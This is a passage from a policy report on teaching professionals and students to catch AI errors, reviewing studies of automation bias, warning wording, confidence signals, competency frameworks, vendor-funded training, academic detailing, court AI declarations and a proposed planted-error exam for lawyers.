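The best sign that teaching can help people catch AI errors comes from French schoolchildren. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, discussed common problems in the models' answers, and practised in small groups. For each exercise they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

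Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. The pupils didn't know this. Those who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group.

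They also used the good prompts nearly as often as the other pupils did (74.4% against 79.2%, a difference that could be chance), so they seem to have become more selective without becoming much more suspicious generally. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately too, and their final scores were modestly higher.

The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups might have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days, and the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. A hospital could copy the format fairly easily by giving doctors AI-written notes with and without errors and asking them to decide which to sign.

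Reviews of medical teaching support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues (2026), in *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, examined 20 studies and found that simulations, workshops and project work were consistently associated with good educational outcomes, though these included many things besides catching errors. Some medical teachers have begun to focus on catching errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

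Encountering a real error may also teach people to check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Indian law students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. Finding fabricated citations may have made students more careful, or careful students may have found more of them by checking. The survey measured both at the same time, so it can't distinguish these explanations. But 71.1% of the students had no formal training in the ethical use of AI, so many of those who checked had probably learned to do so some other way.

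Long professional experience helps people catch AI errors, but even experienced professionals can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

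### Why feedback may not be enough

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn a tool's weaknesses by seeing how their patients fare. They used a fictitious disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

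The labels were uninformative, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians had enough information to discover this, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not notice that either.

One reason is that people who follow a label also shape the evidence they see. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive to it and 18 of the 30 labelled barely sensitive. On average, 19.5 patients in the first group will recover and 15 in the second, so the labels look right, but the difference arises only because she treated more of the first group. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, or ignore the label for a while.

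The doctors in this experiment had no training in how to test an AI's labels and no particular reason to doubt them. A course that combined feedback with training in how to test labels might do better. The doctors also knew nothing else about the patients, whereas in a real clinic they might notice other signs that a label was wrong. Still, the result gives employers reason to doubt that staff will discover a tool's faults simply by using it.

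### Changing the tool

Training can do little for professionals who already know that AI makes errors but don't check its output. In *Kaur v. Desso*, a New York case, a lawyer admitted he had known that AI tools invent citations and quotations but said he had felt rushed by an imminent deportation, according to Thomson Reuters. The court fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on AI, though a reminder when he filed might have helped him more.

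The wording of a reminder can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with a faulty AI. People followed the AI's mistakes less often when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias later, when working without it.

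In the third experiment, even with a warning, people who had the AI made more errors than people who didn't. Most people could do the task well unaided, so this result may not apply to difficult work where the AI offers more help. Anyone writing a course or a product page can use the finding about the effect of wording.

Adding explanations to the AI's advice is a popular remedy, with mixed results. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study they cite, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

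A signal attached to each answer may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, all of whom had AI training. Each doctor could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores.

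Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Since every doctor had taken training, this is evidence that changing the tool can prevent mistakes that training doesn't. The trial can't show which part of the signal helped, or whether untrained doctors would have improved as much.

If all three models behind the signal made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer, and the dermatology study suggests how persuasive that could be. The researchers also planted the errors in this trial, and other models may catch planted errors more easily than errors they would tend to make themselves.

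Designers can also change the order of work. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the doctor and the AI each assess a case separately before the AI combined their views. A doctor who has already settled on an answer can compare it with the AI's. According to Bokov and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

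## What would independent standards require, and would they work?

A standard for training professionals about AI would have to specify what they must learn, who may teach them, who pays, and how to test the result. Several groups have published detailed lists of what to teach, perhaps because that is the least controversial of these decisions.

### What to teach

Medicine has two recent frameworks, both written by university teachers. AI-PACE, by McGrath and colleagues, runs from the first year of medical school into practice. Under it, doctors learn to assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, and to avoid both over-reliance and unwarranted suspicion. Mahmud and colleagues sort residents into Observers, who know roughly what AI can and cannot do; Adopters, who use it critically; and Innovators, who help evaluate and build it.

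In May 2026, the Practising Law Institute, a nonprofit course provider in New York, published *The AI-Ready Lawyer*, which describes 20 skills at three levels. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor issued a voluntary AI literacy framework for workers of every kind.

| Framework | On recognising errors | Practice it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Know the sources of error and recognise automation bias | Case studies of AI failures; checking output during clinical training |
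| Mahmud and colleagues | Identify possible errors and consider how they might affect care | Comparing AI recommendations with clinical guidelines |
| Practising Law Institute | Check citations against primary sources; predict which tasks produce unreliable output | Exercises with planted errors |
| U.S. Department of Labor | Check facts, completeness and logic | Comparing AI work with human work |

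The Labor Department's framework covers omissions most explicitly, because it includes checking for missing steps as well as false statements. At the beginner level of the lawyers' framework, a lawyer knows that AI invents citations and notices clearly inadequate output. Renfer's brief was not clearly inadequate, so he would have needed the middle level, at which a lawyer consistently checks citations against the sources.

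The frameworks for residents and lawyers both list critical evaluation of vendors' claims only at the highest level. In a large hospital or law firm, a few experts can do this for everyone. A lawyer who practises alone chooses her own software, so she needs that skill long before she needs to design workflows for colleagues.

The main objection to all four frameworks is that a school could adopt any of them without changing what its graduates can do. None sets the share of errors that a competent person should catch. The Practising Law Institute sensibly kept its framework general so that it would outlast particular tools, but a general aim is easier to satisfy with a lecture. Medical timetables are already full, so McGrath and colleagues suggest fitting AI into existing statistics and clinical teaching. They report that, as of May 2026, neither the accreditor of US medical schools nor the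 ACGME had binding standards specific to AI. A 2025 conference that the ACGME co-sponsored had recommended changing accreditation to account for AI.

### Who may teach

ACCME now judges eligibility by a company's main business, which probably leaves most AI scribe companies eligible. One reform would make every company that sells AI to clinicians ineligible. Employees of these companies could then no longer decide what accredited courses teach about their products, and lecturers would have to disclose ties to the companies. But a rule this broad could exclude well-informed teachers and universities that license out software.

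A narrower rule would restrict only what a company's employees teach about its own product. An employee of a company that sells an AI scribe could demonstrate the scribe and answer questions, but someone else would write and deliver the lesson on its errors and on when not to use it. The employee could still teach a general class on language models. This would leave a gap, because a general class can also help the seller, for example by presenting hallucination as a fault of other companies' chatbots.

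Requiring only disclosure would be cheaper and would bar no one from teaching, but it works only if learners know how much to discount what they hear. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The effect may be weaker in a classroom because lecturers have reputations to protect, but disclosure is still a poor substitute for having someone without a stake write the lesson on errors.

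The same question arises about the people who write the standards. Farrah Pepper began working on the lawyers' framework as an in-house lawyer at Marsh, an insurance broker, and finished it as an employee of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. In the American Arbitration Association's *What Does It Mean to Be an AI-Ready Lawyer?*, a podcast transcript, she said she hoped that certificates from Harvey's own academy would correspond to the framework's levels. That could spare lawyers overlapping certificates, but it could also give a vendor's course the authority of a standard that looks independent.

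The transcript contains no sign that Harvey influenced the text, and many other people worked on it. But the framework's advice to course providers covers exercises, supervisors and updates, but not speakers' financial ties. Vendors also set up such groups themselves. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Helping the legal profession get AI‑ready* (2026) announced an advisory board of educators, practitioners and judges to guide the profession's response to AI.

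### Who pays

A pooled fund lets companies pay for education without choosing the subject or the speaker. Stanford's medical school did this in 2008, when it stopped accepting company money for particular courses but allowed gifts to a fund that the school would allocate. Pfizer gave $3 million on similar terms in 2010. The school still knows who gave the money, though, and may hope for more. A pool works best with many donors. Two companies supply almost all the published funding for the teachers' union academy, so calling that money a pool would change little.

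A levy gives companies no choice about paying, so a course can criticise a product without losing its funding. Vermont charges drug makers an annual fee linked to the state's spending on their drugs, and part of the money supports independent education for prescribers. An AI levy would be harder to define. If a state charged 0.5% on AI scribe subscriptions costing $1,200 a year, it would raise $6 from each, or $600,000 from 100,000 subscriptions. But the levy would not cover doctors who use an ordinary chatbot, and the companies could add the $6 to their prices.

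Public funding avoids both problems but depends on the government's budget. From 1998, Australia's government funded a national service, later called NPS MedicineWise, that sent educators to GPs. It withdrew the funding at the end of 2022, and the service closed. Government involvement also doesn't necessarily keep vendors out. The U.S. Department of Labor intends to work with the companies that signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education.

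### Educators who visit doctors

Drug companies have long sent sales representatives, known as detailers, to doctors' offices. Academic detailing copies this method, but the visitor is a trained educator, often a pharmacist, who discusses the evidence and encourages a specific change. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai of Harvard published the best-known early trial of this approach in 1983. Visits combined with mailed material cut doctors' prescribing of three overused groups of drugs by 14% compared with a control group, while mailed material alone made no clear difference.

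*Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) provides the largest body of evidence, reviewing 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the main comparison, the typical visit programme raised compliance with the desired practice by 5.6 percentage points. The effect on prescribing was fairly consistent, with a median of 4.8 points and the middle half of results between 3.0 and 6.5. For other kinds of behaviour, such as offering screening tests, the median was 6.0 points, but the middle half ranged from 3.6 to 16.0, and the reviewers could not explain this variation.

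Checking AI output is one of those other kinds of behaviour, so the effect of a visit would be hard to predict. The review's search for trials ended in March 2007, so none of them could have involved today's AI tools. But it does show that independent education can change what professionals do at work.

Visits are expensive because the educator sees few people at a time. *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals* adds the cost of persuading doctors to the cost of the treatment. This added cost shrinks when the visit changes more behaviour, the change lasts longer, each patient gains more, or the practice is larger.

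The same reasoning applies to AI scribes. Suppose a visit costs $400 per doctor and raises the share of notes she checks properly by 5.6 percentage points for a year. If one note in 100 contains a serious error that a check would catch, the cost per error caught depends heavily on how much she uses the scribe.

| AI notes signed in a year | Extra notes checked | Serious errors caught | Visit cost per error caught |
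|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 224 | 2.2 | $179 |
| 400 | 22 | 0.2 | $1,786 |

Everything here except the 5.6 points is invented. The time doctors spend checking would add to the bill. The levy described earlier would pay for 1,500 such visits a year, so whoever ran the programme would have to choose carefully which doctors to visit. Group visits would cost less, but the three trials that compared them with individual visits had mixed results.

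An educator visiting a doctor to discuss a drug can bring published trials, but there may be no reliable figures on the errors of a particular AI scribe. The educator could compare a sample of the doctor's notes with the recordings, if the practice had kept them and patients had agreed. The doctor would then learn which mistakes her scribe makes. Over many visits, the programme would also collect some of the failure data that vendors keep to themselves.

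### An exam with planted errors

A certificate of attendance does not show that its holder can find an error. The Practising Law Institute considers traditional written tests inadequate too, because checking AI output is a practical skill. It prefers simulations, reviews of real work, observation by supervisors and validated self-assessment. Yet its strategy chief said on the American Arbitration Association podcast that the institute had deliberately attached no certificate to the framework. By contrast, new AI guidelines from LTC4, a nonprofit that certifies lawyers' technology skills, can lead to a certificate of competence, according to Legal IT Insider's *LTC4 launches milestone ‘Working with AI’ core competency* (2026).

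Medical educators have seldom measured skill directly. *Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) found 11 published AI courses for medical students. One used an objective knowledge test, and one explicitly taught students to evaluate AI models critically. McGrath and colleagues want research to measure behaviour and patient outcomes instead of confidence. But for their pilot, a four-week course in California, they plan to use a readiness questionnaire that Ma and colleagues classify as self-reported.

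A better exam could give a lawyer ten short extracts from AI-drafted briefs, together with the cited opinions. Five extracts would be sound and five would contain one error each. To pass, she would have to find at least four errors and approve at least four sound extracts. The second condition would prevent her from passing by objecting to everything. The table shows how often different candidates would pass, assuming they judge each extract independently.

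| Candidate | Chance of finding each error | Chance of approving each sound extract | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 100% | 0% | Never |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Careless | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| Good | 80% | 90% | 68% |
| Excellent | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The exam would stop most careless lawyers but also fail about a third of good ones. One resit on fresh extracts would raise the pass rate to about 90% for good lawyers and 15% for careless ones. Unlimited resits would eventually let nearly everyone through. A longer exam would be fairer, but busy professionals would resent it more.

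Candidates would also know that the extracts contained errors, so the exam would measure whether they can check rather than whether they usually do. Airports have the same problem with luggage screeners, and some address it by occasionally inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display. A hospital could similarly plant errors in draft notes, but an error that stayed in a patient's record could harm the patient.

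The exam would need regular updates because answers leak and new tools make different mistakes. A vendor would have the newest examples but also a reason to prefer errors that its rivals' products make. A licensing body has the authority to run an exam but may lack the staff. It could collect real errors from court orders and insurance claims, and accept examples from vendors but decide itself which to use.

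Candidates might also paste the extracts into a chatbot. An examiner could supervise the exam to prevent this, at some cost. But if chatbots reliably found the planted errors, it would make more sense to require lawyers to check every brief with one than to test whether they can find the errors unaided.

### Declarations and compulsory courses

To reach every lawyer, Pfefferkorn writes, every type of court would have to require lawyers to declare in each case that they understand AI tools are fallible and have educated their staff. Every state bar would also have to require continuing education on AI tools for legal research, as many now do for substance abuse and the elimination of bias. She presents this more to show how hard it is to get lawyers' attention than as a finished plan.

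Even then, she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file false citations anyway. She hopes the number will fall as awareness spreads.

Experience in Canada supports her doubts about declarations. Since December 2023 the Federal Court has required a declaration in any document containing AI-generated content. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. He also remarked, in Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when someone at a conference asks who uses AI, more than half the people in the room raise their hands. Some of them probably use it only for emails or research, but it is still hard to believe that so few filings contained AI-generated content.

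Pfefferkorn's declaration would be harder to avoid, because every lawyer would have to sign it whether or not she had used AI. But a lawyer who signs the same statement in every case will soon stop reading it.

Ontario more specifically requires lawyers to certify that the authorities in every written argument are authentic, whether or not they used AI (Macintosh Zheng, 2026, *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*). A lawyer can't honestly sign that certificate without doing some checking, though it doesn't cover quotations. Two-thirds of the courts and tribunals Macintosh Zheng examined had no AI policy, and 19 required disclosure.

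Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who builds online legal tools, recommends that courts promise not to hold AI use against anyone who discloses it. He also wants courts to show people how to look up a case and how to correct an error they find themselves. The Social Security Tribunal already tells people that a case missing from the legal databases may not exist. This guidance reaches people without lawyers, whom compulsory courses would miss.

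England may use declarations more selectively. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, proposed that a document that names the responsible lawyer should generally need no AI declaration, but that lawyers should have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial (Legal Futures, *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*). Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription and spell-checking. In October the council recommended that courts require declarations of AI use in both witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026).

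The distinction makes sense for evidence, since a court wants a witness's own account. It is less reassuring for legal arguments, because the false citations in *Ayinde* also appeared under lawyers' names.

### What independence costs

An independent teacher usually knows less than the vendor about a product's errors. Independent research is also slow. McGrath and colleagues say peer review usually delays publication by nine to 12 months, so published tests often describe models one or two generations behind those in use. For that reason, they relied partly on AI companies' own technical reports.

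Courses have the same trouble. The Practising Law Institute normally takes six to nine months to plan a programme. It is experimenting with AI agents that prepare the initial materials in an hour or less for volunteer speakers to review. This could keep courses much more up to date, provided the speakers catch the agents' mistakes.

A small practice pays more per person for almost any standard. Suppose an independent course costs $60,000 a year to write and update. A firm with 600 lawyers would pay $100 per lawyer. A lawyer working alone could not afford to commission one, so she would buy something generic or take a vendor's free course. The Practising Law Institute advises her to assess herself, develop her own checking habits and learn from peers. That costs little, but nobody would tell her if she was getting it wrong. Since small firms account for most of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample,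 a standard that only large firms could afford would miss much of the problem.

### Data, registers and safer tools

A law could require vendors to share their error data with educators, which would remove vendors' main advantage as teachers. To be useful, the data would have to show the product version, the date and the type of error, with patients' and clients' details removed. But a company that monitors its product closely will find more errors than a careless rival and look worse. Regulators could reduce that problem by having all vendors run the same tests and letting an auditor repeat some of them.

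A public register could also collect reports of failures from users, following a model from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar register for AI would give teachers real examples from medicine and schools. Like Charlotin's database of court decisions, it could not provide error rates.

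Safer design could help people who already know about errors but don't check. A legal drafting tool could compare every quotation with the published opinion and block export of a brief until the lawyer had resolved each mismatch. That would probably have stopped Renfer's brief. An AI scribe could print "allergies: not heard" instead of omitting allergies from the note. These features would not catch a real case that the tool had described incorrectly, and users might check less carefully once the software had approved a document. They could still make much of today's training unnecessary.

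### A minimal standard for court lawyers

These ideas could fit into a fairly small rule for lawyers who sign court papers in one US state:

- Every two years, a lawyer passes the ten-extract exam, which replaces one hour of her existing continuing education.
- She may prepare however she likes, including with a vendor's course.
- Nobody who works for a legal AI company or owns shares in one may write or mark the exam.
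- The licensing body pays for the exam from licence fees and publishes free practice extracts.
- Examiners replace half the extracts each year, and the rule expires after four years unless an evaluation finds that it reduced false citations.

This standard governs the exam but not the teaching. A vendor could still omit its product's faults from a course, but its students would then be more likely to fail. In a state with 50,000 lawyers, an exam costing $750,000 a year would add $15 to each licence fee. A lawyer practising alone would pay the same as a partner in a large firm, and the exam would take no more of her time than the course it replaced, but she would have less help than the partner if she failed.

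The skill of checking a quotation should become outdated slowly, and not having vendors' data would matter less than in medicine because court opinions are public. The exam would be weakest at testing whether candidates catch omissions. An extract could leave out an important contrary case, but candidates would have to search for it, which takes much longer than checking a page.

The rule would also do little for lawyers who can find errors but feel too rushed to look. The state could require a certificate like Ontario's that also covers quotations, or build a quotation check into the court's electronic filing system. Lawyers might sign the certificate without checking. The electronic check would not depend on their attention, and it would also reach people without lawyers.

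The state could test whether the exam works by introducing it in stages. California already divides lawyers into three groups by surname, with different deadlines for continuing education. If one group took the exam a year before another, researchers could compare random samples of their filings. Suppose 1% of filings contained a false citation or quotation and the exam halved that. Researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same lawyers appeared repeatedly. Software could do the first round of checking. If the samples showed no improvement, the rule would expire and lawyers would no longer have to spend the hour on it.
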